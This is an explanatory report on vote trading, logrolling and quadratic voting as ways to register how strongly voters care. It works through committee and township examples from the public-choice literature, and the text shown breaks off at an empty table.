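# Vote trading, logrolling and quadratic voting as ways to count how strongly people care

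## Why majority rule misses intensity, and two ways to count it

Under majority rule, each member of a group has one vote on a question, and the side with more votes wins. The tally shows which side each voter is on but not the intensity of the voter's preference, meaning how much that voter stands to gain or lose from the decision. Someone who would lose a house to a new road therefore has the same say as someone whose drive would be a minute shorter.

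Economists and political scientists have studied two main ways to count how strongly voters care. The older is vote trading, which is any exchange in which a voter gives up a vote on one matter for something in return. Its best-known form is logrolling, in which legislators exchange votes on one bill for votes on another. The word comes from the American frontier, where neighbours helped each other move felled timber. Logrolling is common enough that the political scientist Arthur Bentley called it "the most characteristic legislative process" in 1908, as quoted in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020). The newer way is quadratic voting, a rule under which a voter may cast several votes on the same question but pays more for each extra vote than for the one before. Some democratic theorists hold that intensity ought not to count.

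Majority rule can block a project that would bring a large net gain. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, imagine a town deciding whether to build a park. The park is worth $100 each to 10,000 residents and would leave 11,000 others $2 worse off each. It loses the vote, and the town forgoes a net gain of $978,000. Majority rule can also approve a project that brings a net loss. If two people gain 100 each and a third loses 300, the project passes two to one. Taking turns does not help, because after three such projects, with each person losing once, each has gained 200 and lost 300.

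A majority vote picks the option with the larger total gain when voters have similar intensities, at least on average, and vote sincerely (Charroin and Vanberg 2024, *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*). Voting sincerely means voting on each measure according to one's own preference on that measure. The park vote violates the first condition, and vote traders deliberately give up sincere voting.

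People wanted to register intensity before they had ballots. In the Spartan assembly, citizens shouted for or against, and men shut in a nearby house, who could hear the crowd but not see it, judged which shout was louder. Posner and Weyl observe that a vehement minority could outshout a lukewarm majority, provided the minority was not too small.

### Three legislators and two projects

A committee of three legislators can show how vote trading works. It decides on two projects, A and B, by separate majority votes. The numbers below are what each legislator gains or loses if a project passes. A rejected project is worth 0 to everyone.

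| | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 5 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Project B | −2 | 5 | −2 | +1 |

A could be a road in the first legislator's district and B a road in the second's, with all three districts sharing the cost. If everyone votes sincerely, legislators 2 and 3 defeat A, and legislators 1 and 3 defeat B. All three legislators end with 0, although each project would have added 1 to total welfare, the sum of everyone's gains and losses.

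The table assumes that preferences are separable, meaning that a legislator's view of one project does not depend on what happens to the other. Miller's *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* (1977) describes this as preferring one position on a bill to another regardless of how the other bills come out. Many real preferences are not separable. If B were a bridge and A the only road leading to it, legislator 2 might want the road only if the bridge went ahead. The table also assumes that payoffs add up, so a legislator's result from both projects is the sum of the two entries in that legislator's column.

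Now suppose legislators 1 and 2 make a deal. Legislator 1 votes for B, legislator 2 votes for A, and legislator 3 still votes against both. Each project passes two to one. Legislators 1 and 2 each get 5 − 2 = 3, and legislator 3 gets −4, for a total of +2.

Neither trader could have gained alone. If legislator 1 votes for B and gets nothing in return, B passes and legislator 1 is 2 worse off. In general, as Miller explains, when preferences are separable and every vote is a plain yes or no, a voter acting alone can do no better than to vote sincerely. Trades also usually require trust. Suppose A comes to a vote first and passes with legislator 2's promised support. Legislator 1 would then do best by breaking the promise and voting against B, for a payoff of 5 instead of 3.

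Small assemblies can partly solve this problem through vote trading, because members vote openly, meet again, and can see who kept a bargain. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock contrast these assemblies with referendums in the chapter *Simple Majority Voting* of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the book that started the modern study of the subject. A citizen in a referendum holds one vote among thousands, does not know when the next question will come up, and casts a secret ballot that no trading partner can check.

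According to the same chapter, trading changes a result only when the minority on an issue cares more about it than the majority does. Otherwise, the minority has no reason to give up enough on other issues to win people over. In the committee, if each 5 in the table were a 2, the deal would leave legislators 1 and 2 with 0, no better off than before.

### Pivotal votes and the legislator left out

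To trade votes, a legislator who cares a great deal must also have a useful vote to offer. A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the result. In the sincere vote on A, the "no" votes of legislators 2 and 3 are both pivotal, since either legislator could pass the project by switching. Legislator 1's "yes" is not pivotal, because A fails whichever way legislator 1 votes. When two voters trade and both strictly gain, each must be giving up a pivotal vote, a result that Casella and Macé treat as basic to the theory. If a committee of five rejects a project four to one, its sponsor must win over two opponents, because with only one the project would still lose three to two.

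Miller reviews a standard list of conditions for a trade between two people, and legislators 1 and 2 meet all of them. They take opposite sides on both projects. Each is in the majority on one project and the minority on the other, cares more about the project where they are outvoted, and holds a pivotal vote on the project where they are in the majority.

Legislator 3 took no part in the deal and loses 4 by it. A loss that a trade imposes on outsiders is an external cost. Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* applies this already conventional term to collective decisions, but defines it more broadly, as any cost that a person expects to bear because of other people's actions over which he or she has no direct control. That could include even a dislike of the colour of a colleague's car. Outsiders can also gain from a trade. Whether they gain or lose depends partly on the voting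 rule. Charroin and Vanberg note that trades may hurt outsiders under majority rule but not when every project needs unanimous consent. Under unanimity, legislator 3 would have voted both projects down.

### Promises, packages and payments

Legislators 1 and 2 used explicit logrolling, an agreement to exchange votes on separate measures. The committee could have reached the same outcome without any promises if the chair had put A and B into one bill, so that both passed or both failed. The bill would be worth 3 to legislator 1, 3 to legislator 2 and −4 to legislator 3, and it would pass two to one with everybody voting sincerely on the package. This is bundling, or implicit logrolling. It removes the danger of a broken promise, and it gives much influence to whoever writes the bill. *Simple Majority Voting* extends the idea to elections, where parties assemble programmes from many policies.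 A voter who cares intensely about one policy may support the party that offers it while disliking the rest of its programme.

Legislators can also trade votes for money. If the payoffs in the table are sums of money, legislator 1 could pay 3 to legislator 2 in return for a vote for A. The project passes, and after the payment legislator 1 gains 2, legislator 2 gains 1, and legislator 3 loses 2. The payment only moves money between legislators, so A's total is still +1. Any price between 2 and 5 would have left legislators 1 and 2 both better off.

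A vote differs from an ordinary good because, as Casella and Macé stress, its value lies in the influence it gives, which depends on how all the other votes are distributed. Legislator 3 would also have sold for anything above 2, and before the sale that vote was as useful to legislator 1 as legislator 2's. Once legislator 2 has sold, A passes anyway, and legislator 3's vote on it is worth nothing to anyone.

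Scholars define these terms differently. Miller, for example, uses "logrolling" for deals made by a coalition large enough to impose the result and "vote trading" for deals among voters who may lack that power. In a committee of three, the two are the same because any two members form a majority. In this report, "logrolling" means any exchange of votes for votes, and "vote trading" also includes selling votes for money.

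### The quadratic rule

Quadratic voting doesn't require a trading partner. A voter pays *v*² to cast *v* votes on a question, and the side with more votes wins.

| Votes cast on a question | Total cost | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |

Voters may buy votes with either money or credits. Posner and Weyl propose that people buy votes from the government with money, and that the government then return the revenue in equal shares. If a town of 1,000 people raises $10,000, everyone receives $10, so a resident who spent $9 on three votes ends up $1 ahead.

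Credits are an artificial currency, which some authors call "voices". Every voter receives the same number and can spend them only on votes, so personal wealth gives no advantage. This version requires several questions, because voters need a reason to save credits. With 16 credits, a voter can cast four votes on one question or two votes on each of four questions. Casella and Macé describe such schemes as letting voters trade votes with themselves, because a voter can give up weight on some questions to gain it on another without anyone else's agreement.

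Suppose each legislator in the committee casts votes in proportion to what they have at stake. Legislator 1 casts five votes for A, and the other two cast two each against it, so A wins five to four. B wins by the same margin with the roles reversed. The outcome is the same as under the logroll, but nobody has voted against their own view of a project. The argument for a quadratic price depends on whether people have reason to buy votes in that proportion.

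### Better by which yardstick?

The logroll raised total welfare from 0 to 2 but left one person considerably worse off. Whether that is an improvement depends on which of three common standards you use. The standards are easiest to compare with all four possible outcomes side by side.

| Outcome | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
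| Only A passes | 5 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Only B passes | −2 | 5 | −2 | +1 |
| Both pass | 3 | 3 | −4 | +2 |

Passing both projects is best by the utilitarian standard of total welfare. That standard counts a gain of 5 to one person as larger than losses of 2 each to two others, so anyone who doubts that gains and losses can be compared across people will also doubt this conclusion.

A Pareto comparison avoids that problem because it depends only on whether anyone is worse off. An outcome is Pareto inferior if some available alternative would be better for at least one person and worse for nobody. None of the four outcomes is Pareto inferior, because every move from one to another hurts somebody, so the standard cannot rank the logroll against no trade. Very lopsided results can also pass the test. *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, another chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's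 book, considers three road projects competing for a fixed grant. Splitting the grant equally between two of them and giving the third nothing is not Pareto inferior.

With compensation, all three legislators could be better off than with no projects. If legislators 1 and 2 each paid 2.5 to legislator 3 after both projects passed, the payoffs would be 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Such payments are possible because the total payoff is positive, but the trade doesn't oblige anyone to make them.

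The third standard is the Condorcet winner, an outcome that would beat every other possible outcome in a head-to-head majority vote. If project A is considered by itself, rejection is the Condorcet winner because two of the three legislators want the project to fail, even though passing it would produce higher total welfare.

When both projects are under consideration, there is no Condorcet winner. Starting from the logroll, legislator 3 can offer to vote for B if legislator 2 drops A. That raises legislator 2's payoff from 3 to 5 and cuts legislator 3's loss from 4 to 2. But legislators 1 and 3, who each lose 2 from B, would both rather have nothing pass, and legislators 1 and 2 prefer their original deal to nothing. Each outcome therefore loses to another by majority vote, a pattern known as a majority cycle or the paradox of voting.

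The example illustrates a general result. Casella and Macé show that when preferences are separable, only the result of sincere voting without any trade can be a Condorcet winner. Any other outcome settles at least one measure against the majority's wishes, so a majority would prefer the outcome that reverses that one decision. In the committee, the sincere result loses two to one to the logroll, so there is no Condorcet winner. Miller concludes more generally that, for separable yes-or-no votes, there must be a majority cycle whenever a majority can gain by agreeing to depart from the sincere result.

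In a larger committee, such as one with five members, two members may gain from a trade that the other three dislike. A Condorcet winner can then exist, and the trade moves the committee away from it.

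## The case for vote trading

In 1908, Arthur Bentley described logrolling as compromise in practice. "It is trading. It is the adjustment of interests," he wrote in a passage that Casella and Macé quote, adding that Congress had never legislated in any other way. Bentley was describing how laws get made, but half a century later economists began to argue that vote trading also leads to better decisions than majority rule without it.

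Tullock (1959) made that argument in *Problems of Majority Voting* with a story about farmers and roads. He and Buchanan reworked the article into *Simple Majority Voting*, and the sociologist James Coleman sided with them in 1966.

### What the traders gain

Members of a committee that meets once to decide one question have nothing to trade, but most groups make many decisions, and their members care about different ones. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a voter who ranks every possible measure by personal importance. The voter gains by accepting an unwelcome decision near the bottom of the list in return for a welcome one near the top. Further deals help until the next concession would do the voter as much harm as the support gained in return would do good. A partner with a different ranking can gain from the same deals, much as two people gain by swapping goods they value differently. Miller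 begins his summary of their position by treating the right to vote on an issue as an economic good.

Vote trading can stop measures as well as pass them. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a national referendum on barring Southern Democrats from free radio time. The measure might win 51 per cent of the vote even if few of its supporters cared much about it. They argue it would fail in Congress because allies of the threatened minority would trade support on other bills for votes against it. Many people vote in referendums out of duty, and their slight preferences can decide a matter that others care about deeply.

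They conclude that, by the Pareto standard, almost any system that lets people who care strongly about an issue compensate those who care little is better than one that weights everybody equally on every issue. That follows for the people who make the exchange, but not for anyone outside it, as Tullock's own example shows.

### One hundred farmers and their roads

A township has 100 farmers with similar farms. They can reach the state highways only by local roads, which the township maintains. Four or five farmers depend on each stretch of local road. Any farmer can call a vote on repairing a road, and if a majority agrees, all 100 share the cost through the property tax. When the farmers vote sincerely on one repair at a time, every repair is voted down, because about 95 of them would be paying for a road they do not use.

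Each farmer could instead choose a general standard of upkeep, weighing the cost of good roads against the benefit, and vote for any repair that the standard calls for, no matter whose road it is. Every road would then stay at the level preferred by the median farmer, the one in the middle of the range. Buchanan and Tullock call people who vote this way "Kantians". They treat the result as more or less correct, although not fully efficient, and use it as a benchmark.

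But a farmer can do better by voting for every repair to their own road and against all the others. If the neighbours on that road do the same, they get a better road than anyone else while the rest of the township pays most of the bill. Suppose 51 farmers become "maximizers" of this kind and band together. They keep their own roads in excellent condition, and the 49 remaining Kantians pay for those roads while their own fall apart. The 49 then have good reason to become maximizers too. They need to win over only two of the 51 to form a new majority, which would be just as easy to break up.

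Since no coalition of 51 is stable, Tullock expected the farmers to end up with overlapping deals. The people on each road would trade support with the people on enough other roads to reach a majority, and those allies would have other allies. When farmers judge whether their deals are worthwhile, they count only the tax for the roads they have agreed to support. They have to pay for roads that pass without their votes whatever deals they make, so they leave that tax out, and the township spends too much as a result.

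Suppose 100 farmers live on 20 roads, five to a road, and each repair costs $100, or $1 per farmer. A repair needs 51 votes, so the five farmers on a road trade votes with the farmers on ten other roads, which gives them 55. Each farmer therefore votes for 11 repairs, at a cost of $11, and gains from the trades if their own repair is worth more than that to them. The other nine repairs pass despite that farmer's vote against them and cost the farmer another $9.

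| Value of a repair to each of the five farmers on the road | Total value of a $100 repair | Each farmer's result without trading | Each farmer's result with overlapping deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $150 | 0 | 30 − 20 = +$10 |
| $15 | $75 | 0 | 15 − 20 = −$5 |

When repairs are worth more than they cost, trading makes every farmer better off. When they are worth only $15, less than they cost, each farmer still gains $4 from his own deals, but everyone ends up $5 poorer. The farmers on one road could lose even more by refusing to deal. If their former allies found replacements, those farmers would pay $19 each for other people's roads and get nothing. In Tullock's version, the farmers also choose how well to maintain the roads, and every road ends up in better and more expensive condition than makes sense even for the people who live on it.

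A farmer who foresaw this might refrain from maximizing for fear that everyone else would follow. Buchanan and Tullock reply that the first farmer to maximize gains in the meantime. They also argue that if the fear is strong enough to restrain the first farmer, it should also restrain the other 99 after the first has defected, so the first farmer had nothing to fear. They accept that farmers might hold back if they all trusted one another completely, but consider this highly improbable.

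The township could agree on a formula for when to repair a road, or leave the decision to one official, because road projects resemble each other. The authors could not imagine a formula for weighing irrigation in the West against payments to Midwestern farmers to grow less, aid to Israel and the dredging of Baltimore's harbour. Yet they expected the same overspending wherever a programme's benefits are more concentrated than its costs. They expected much less of it on police protection that serves everyone and is paid for by general taxes. Similarly, they expected general tax rates to be too high, with exemptions for every group able to bargain for one.

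### Why the overspending did not change their minds

Buchanan and Tullock still defended logrolling, for several reasons. One is that without trading the township repairs no roads, which costs every farmer $10 in the $30 case. Another is that the Kantian benchmark shares the basic weakness of majority rule. The median farmer's standard prevails even if a minority cares intensely about better roads and the majority hardly minds. In that case, they argue, the extra repairs from logrolling could make everyone better off.

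In one example, Easterners want water projects across the whole country, Southerners are indifferent, and each group of Westerners wants only its own local project. A general programme can pass only if the Westerners trade votes with each other, so the Easterners should welcome a logroll they take no part in. But they gain only because they happen to want the projects the Westerners are trading votes for.

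Buchanan and Tullock's main answer is that majority rule itself is at fault, because it forces a minority to accept decisions without compensation. Anyone who assembles a majority can ignore 49 per cent of the voters and still make them pay part of the bill. They add that the average voter would lose nearly half the time under a pure referendum system too. On this view, a ban on trading would leave the external costs of majority rule in place and take away a minority's means of defending itself.

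If the voting rule is at fault, a stricter one should help. Buchanan and Tullock say that requiring more than a simple majority would reduce spending on roads and bring each farmer's private calculation closer to the true one. In the round-number example, if a repair needed 80 votes, the farmers on each road would have to find allies on 15 others and count $16 in tax. They would give up the repair worth $15 to each of them but still agree to the one worth $30. Under unanimity they would count the full $20, and only repairs worth more than their cost would go ahead.

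But getting all 100 voters to agree takes far more bargaining than getting 51 of them, and any one voter can hold out for better terms. Buchanan and Tullock therefore do not recommend unanimity for everything. They weigh a rule's external costs against the time and effort needed to reach decisions under it, and accept that simple majority may sometimes be best.

### What money would add

*Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality* considers a different remedy, side payments, in which voters transfer money to each other as part of a deal. One of its examples, scaled up to whole dollars, starts with three people who hold $4 each. Their roads need no work, and each dollar spent on repairs yields only five-sixths of a dollar in benefits. Two of them can still gain by forming a majority, taxing away all $12 and spending $6 on each of their own roads. Each of the two then has $5 in benefits,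 the third person has nothing, and the group's total has fallen from $12 to $10.

With side payments, the third person could give each of the others $1.25 to leave the money alone. The others would then have $5.25 each and the third person $1.50, so all three would be better off than if the work had gone ahead. The payments would prevent the waste, but the third person would still lose $2.50 to a threat.

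Buchanan and Tullock also argue that full side payments would prevent such waste under any voting rule, even a dictatorship. Suppose a grant would be worth $10 if spent on the first person's road, $5 on the second's and $1 on the third's. If the second person had sole power to decide, their best choice would be to sell the decision to the first for between $5 and $10. The money would go where it brought the most benefit, whoever was in charge. Only unanimity also ensures that no decision leaves anyone worse off. Without side payments, though, a group that requires unanimity can still miss improvements, because the people who would lose from a valuable project will veto it.

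It seems to follow that people should be free to buy and sell votes, a conclusion that *The Calculus of Consent* calls paradoxical. The book later explains why a rational citizen might still want a ban on this. Its argument for side payments assumes a perfect vote market. In a real one, the most eager buyers might deal only with the most indifferent sellers, and the resulting coalitions might become permanent. The book treats logrolling as a reasonable middle course, since it gives minorities some protection without an open market.

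### Two claims about majority cycles

Tullock also thought that logrolling solved a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow had identified in 1951. Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Majority rule fails because it can produce majority cycles. In an appendix to *The Calculus of Consent*, Tullock argued, in Casella and Macé's restatement, that vote trading will reach the Condorcet winner if one exists and will otherwise keep majority cycles from developing. Where logrolling is the norm, he wrote, "the problem of the cyclical majority vanishes". Coleman similarly wrote, as Miller quotes him, that exchanges of votes bring "freedom from Arrow's impossibility theorem".

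Tullock reasoned partly from how legislatures appeared to behave. He suspected that cycles should be very common when an assembly votes on many options in pairs, yet he knew of no parliament where one had occurred, and logrolling seemed the most likely explanation. This is weak evidence, because an assembly that stops voting once an option has won never finds out whether another would have beaten it. Casella and Macé admire the argument's originality but consider Tullock's models too informal to establish either of his claims. According to Miller, about half a dozen scholars had separately reached the opposite of the second claim by the mid-1970s.

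### Why traders keep their promises

Like legislator 1 in the committee of three, farmers whose own road has already been repaired would be best off breaking their promises. No court will enforce a promise to vote a certain way, so the case for logrolling depends on people having some other reason to keep their word.

The most obvious is that they will need each other again. *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions* (Macé and Treibich, 2023) works out when that is enough. In its example, a committee of three votes on an endless series of proposals of two types. A type A proposal gives the members payoffs of 5, 1 and −3, and a type B proposal gives them 5, −1 and −1. The payoffs are assigned to members at random each time. Both types add to total welfare, but under sincere majority voting every A passes two to one and every B fails two to one.

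Everyone would do better if the committee passed both types, since each member would then gain 1 per decision on average. The members can agree to support B proposals, with the understanding that if anyone refuses, they will all return permanently to sincere voting. Suppose half of all proposals are type A, and the deciding vote on a B proposal belongs to a member who would lose 1 if it passed. If this member values each decision at 90 per cent of the one before, all later decisions together count as much as nine decisions made now. Voting yes then gives the member −1 now and 9 later, a total of 8, while voting no gives 0 now and 4.5 later, because only A proposals will pass from then on. A less patient member, who values each decision at half the one before, would refuse, because voting yes would give a total of 0 and voting no would give 0.5.

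In general, if *δ* is the value of each decision relative to the one before and *p* is the share of type A proposals, cooperation under majority rule requires *δ* to be at least 1/(2 − *p*). Under unanimity, *δ* must always be at least 3/4, because the member who loses 3 from a type A proposal must also vote yes. When more than two-thirds of proposals are type A, cooperation is easier to sustain under unanimity. If it breaks down there, nothing ever passes, which members fear more than a return to sincere majority voting.

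*Repeated Majority Voting* (Macé and Treibich, 2024) concludes from a general version of the model that repetition can make majority voting significantly more efficient. Repetition may also explain why many committees decide by consensus when their rules require only a majority. Members vote for proposals they mildly dislike because they expect others to do the same for them. This reasoning suits a body such as the Council of the European Union, which passes more than 300 legislative acts a year. But it assumes that all members have the same prospects at the outset. A member who expected to lose from most proposals would have much less reason to cooperate.

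Legislators can also protect a deal by including more people than they need. Macé and Treibich describe a model by Carrubba and Volden (2000) in which a coalition passes a series of bills, each of which benefits one member at the expense of all other legislators. Members may desert once their own bills have passed. In a legislature of five, a coalition of three cannot survive this, because a single deserter can defeat every later bill. With a fourth member, each bill still passes if one person deserts, so nobody gains by deserting alone, but the legislature has to pay for another bill. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that deals would hold, so the farmers in their example had no reason to seek more than a bare majority.

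Neither explanation covers a vote after which the members will never deal with each other again. A purely selfish person would break a promise at that point, and anyone who foresaw this would be reluctant to go first. Experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy (2014, 2020) suggest that people often behave better than that. Macé and Treibich report that participants who had benefited from another person's vote against that person's own interest returned the favour when they could. Some participants cast such votes early in the sequence, trusting that others would repay them.

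Some legislators even give votes away. In *Generous Legislators?*, Hortala-Vallve (2011) models bargaining in a legislature as a repeated game and finds that legislators who bear the costs of a logroll without sharing its benefits may break it up by offering their support for nothing. In the committee of three, legislator 3 could break up the trade by offering to vote for B if legislator 2 dropped A. The offer works even without that condition, because once legislator 2 is sure of getting B, he or she has no reason to support A and will vote against it.

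## The case that trades harm those left out

Suppose the projects before the committee of three become more expensive, so that each legislator who loses from a project now loses 3 instead of 2.

| | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 5 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Project B | −3 | 5 | −3 | −1 |
| Both pass | 2 | 2 | −6 | −2 |

Legislators 1 and 2 still gain 2 each from trading votes, because each accepts a loss of 3 to get 5. But legislator 3 now loses 6, so the trade lowers total welfare by 2, whereas the original trade raised it by 2.

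Neither trader's calculation includes the losses to other members. Each compares a gain of 5 on one project with a loss on the other, so they will trade whenever that loss is less than 5. But two people bear a loss on each project, so total welfare rises only if each person's loss is less than 2.5. If it is between 2.5 and 5, the trade benefits both traders but leaves the committee worse off in total. How often real trades fall in that range depends on how the strength of preferences varies among members.

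### Three trades that leave everyone worse off

The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams wanted to reconcile this kind of harm with Buchanan and Tullock's defence of logrolling. Distrust of the practice was old. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) found from historical dictionaries that writers had used the word "logrolling" disapprovingly about politics since 1812, but never about moving timber. They accepted that traders gain and that outsiders may lose, and asked what happens when everybody trades.

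Their best-known example, as Casella and Macé present it, has three voters and six proposals. Each number is the amount a voter gains or loses if a proposal passes.

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

If everyone votes sincerely, all six proposals pass two to one and each voter gets 2. But voter 2 gains 2 if X passes and loses 4 if Y passes, so would gladly give up X to defeat Y. Voter 3 would gladly give up Y to defeat X. Voter 2 therefore votes against X in return for voter 3's vote against Y, and both proposals fail. Voters 1 and 2 then make a similar trade over W and Z, and voters 1 and 3 make one over T and V.

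| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After voters 2 and 3 trade (X and Y fail) | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After voters 1 and 2 trade (W and Z fail too) | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| After voters 1 and 3 trade (T and V fail too) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With every trade, the two partners gain 2 each and the third voter loses 6, as in the committee with the expensive projects. Each voter trades twice and sits out once, gaining 4 and losing 6. All three end up 2 worse off than when they started, so the final outcome is Pareto inferior to the original one.

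No voter could have avoided this by refusing to trade. If voter 1 refuses, voters 2 and 3 can still make their deal, which leaves voter 1 with −4. If voters 2 and 3 do not deal with each other, voter 1 can trade with both and finish with 6. Trading is better for voter 1 either way, and the same is true of the other two. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by acting selfishly whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody did.

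Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society but that systematic trading can hurt everyone. Their example does not support the claim about occasional trading, because the first trade already reduces total welfare from 6 to 4. For systematic trading, they had in mind the American tariff described in E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study. The tariff began as an attempt to protect a few deserving industries, but the final law protected so many that the policy no longer made sense.

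### Why both partners must give up a pivotal vote

Before the first trade, X was passing with the support of voters 1 and 2. Once voter 3 holds voter 2's vote on X as well as their own, they can cast two votes against X and defeat it. Voter 2's vote on X was therefore pivotal, and so was voter 3's vote on Y.

Riker and Brams saw that a trade between two people can benefit both only if each contributes a pivotal vote. The trade must change at least two results. If it changed only one, both partners would have to favor that change. They would then be on the same side of the proposal, and neither could affect the count by switching to the other's side. So each partner must win on some proposal they would otherwise have lost, and only the other partner's votes can have changed that result.

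Casella and Macé regard this as an essential addition to Buchanan and Tullock's theory, which focused on differences in intensity. It also helps explain who gets hurt. As long as each member still has one vote on each proposal, trading a pivotal vote overturns a majority decision, and the trader's former allies lose. Voter 1 had been winning on X with voter 2 and on Y with voter 3, and lost on both after the trade. In a committee of three, the outsider is always in this position. A larger committee may also have outsiders who were losing on both proposals, and they benefit from the trade.

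### Trading back, paying up and changing the rule

One reply to Riker and Brams is that the three voters need not stop at 0. If they all agreed to undo their trades, each would have 2 again. But any two of them could then gain by trading, and the whole sequence could begin again.

Casella and Macé point out that voters 2 and 3 could instead follow their deal over X and Y with another over W and V. Only Z and T would then pass, giving voters 2 and 3 a payoff of 5 each and voter 1 a payoff of −8. No further trade could benefit everyone involved in it, because any other combination of results would be worse for voter 2 or voter 3. This outcome is Pareto optimal, yet total welfare has fallen from 6 to 2, and voter 1 is 10 worse off than before.

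Tullock could accept that trading can do damage, since he and Buchanan had already blamed the overspending in his township on majority rule itself. One of their remedies, side payments, would work in the committee with the expensive projects. If legislator 3 paid each of the others 2.5 to drop the trade, the payoffs would be 2.5, 2.5 and −5, which all three prefer to the trade's 2, 2 and −6. Legislator 3 would still lose 5 to prevent two projects that a majority opposed.

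Their other remedy was a stricter voting rule, but Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can arise even when decisions require unanimity. This can be reconciled with Charroin and Vanberg's point that trades cannot hurt outsiders under that rule, because the protection lasts only as long as members keep their own votes. Someone who has traded away a vote on a measure can no longer veto it.

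### Trading and the will of the majority

Tullock had also claimed that vote trading would lead a committee to the Condorcet winner if there was one. In a 1967 comment on Coleman's article, R. E. Park showed why it cannot do so in the way Tullock imagined. When preferences are separable, only the result without trading can be a Condorcet winner, as Joseph Kadane proved independently in 1972. So if a Condorcet winner exists, a committee that votes sincerely will choose it without any trading. Trading can leave that result in place, or replace it and perhaps later restore it.

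Park then argued that no result could be stable if a majority could do better by trading, and that any stable result must be the one reached without trading. Coleman replied that Park's assumptions were unrealistically restrictive. But according to Riker and Brams, by 1969 Coleman had concluded from his own calculations that vote trading is worthwhile only under "absolutely free and frictionless political exchange".

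Riker and Brams also cite a result by Robert Wilson (1969) that weakens Coleman's claim that trading frees a group from Arrow's theorem. Wilson showed that logrolling almost always violates Arrow's condition that a group's choice between two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. A procedure that violates one of Arrow's conditions falls outside the theorem, but it does not meet Arrow's standard.

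Tullock thought that vote trading prevents majority cycles. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, claimed to have proved instead that trading and cycles require the same preferences. Miller accepts this for three voters and two yes-or-no bills, but shows with two examples that it fails in committees of five.

In the first example, bill A passes four to one and bill B passes three to two. The lone opponent of A would give up B to stop A, and the two opponents of B would give up A to stop B. No two of them can make a deal, because defeating A takes two extra votes. But the three are a majority and prefer that both bills fail, so there is a majority cycle without any trade between two people. In the second example, two members can gain from a trade that the other three dislike, so those two want to trade even though there is a Condorcet winner and no cycle.

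Ferejohn (1974) complained in *Sour Notes on the Theory of Vote Trading* that the literature had plenty of intuitive arguments and carefully built examples but few general theorems. He argued that whether a Condorcet winner exists has no logical connection with whether trading reaches a stable outcome. Like Riker and Brams, he suspected that trading might never stabilize if groups larger than two could trade. "We really know very little theoretically about vote trading," he wrote. Most theorists dropped the subject for the next four decades.

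### When trading comes to an end

Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, returned to Ferejohn's question with a more exact model. They treat each vote as a paper ballot marked with its proposal. Traders hand over the ballots themselves, so nobody can break a promise, although the new owner can trade a ballot again. Traders are short-sighted, judging each trade by what would happen if the committee voted straight afterwards. They keep trading until they reach a stable vote allocation, a distribution of votes from which no group of voters can gain by trading further.

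A stable allocation of votes always exists. For example, an allocation is stable if one member holds a majority of the votes on every proposal, because nobody can offer that member anything worth having. It is harder to determine whether voluntary trades will lead to a stable allocation from an ordinary starting point.

Trading always comes to an end when people trade in pairs and exchange only as many votes as they need to change the results. Casella and Palfrey prove this with what they call a voter's score. For each proposal, they multiply the number of votes the voter holds by how much the voter cares about it, whether for or against, and then add the results. In Riker and Brams's example, every voter starts with a score of 18. In each trade, both partners give up a vote on a proposal they rate 2 in importance and receive a vote on one they rate 4, so both scores rise by 2. The trading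 has to stop because no score can go above 54, which is what a voter who held every vote would have.

The score measures potential influence, not welfare. Over the three trades, every voter's score rises from 18 to 22 while their payoff falls from 2 to 0.

In larger groups, a series of trades can lead back to the original outcome. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, seven voters decide on four proposals. Each of the first four voters gains 2 from a different proposal and loses 1 from each of the others. The remaining three voters like all four proposals, which therefore pass four to three. This gives each of the first four voters −1, so they trade votes among themselves to defeat every proposal, raising their payoffs to 0. But voters 1 and 2 can then reverse their part of the deal so that their two proposals pass, which gives each of them 1 and leaves voters 3 and 4 with −2 each. Voters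 3 and 4 respond by reversing their part, which improves their payoffs to −1, and all four proposals pass again.

Casella and Palfrey prove that even in such cases, some sequence of trades leads to a stable allocation. Their result holds for any number of voters and proposals and any separable preferences. If every profitable trade has some chance of happening next, the committee will eventually reach a stable allocation. Riker and Brams, like Ferejohn, were too pessimistic about larger coalitions. Tullock was right that trading can become stable, but the stability does not come from removing majority cycles.

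If coalitions of any size can trade, a stable outcome must also be Pareto optimal. The model assumes that nobody is indifferent between two outcomes, so if an outcome is not Pareto optimal, everyone prefers some other outcome. All the members could then trade votes to reach it, so the first outcome is not stable. Riker and Brams's voters could remain at 0 because no pair could improve on that result, although all three together could. Allowing larger coalitions solves that problem, but it does not protect voter 1 from the stable outcome of 5, 5 and −8.

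A stable outcome may also differ from the Condorcet winner, as in this committee of five.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
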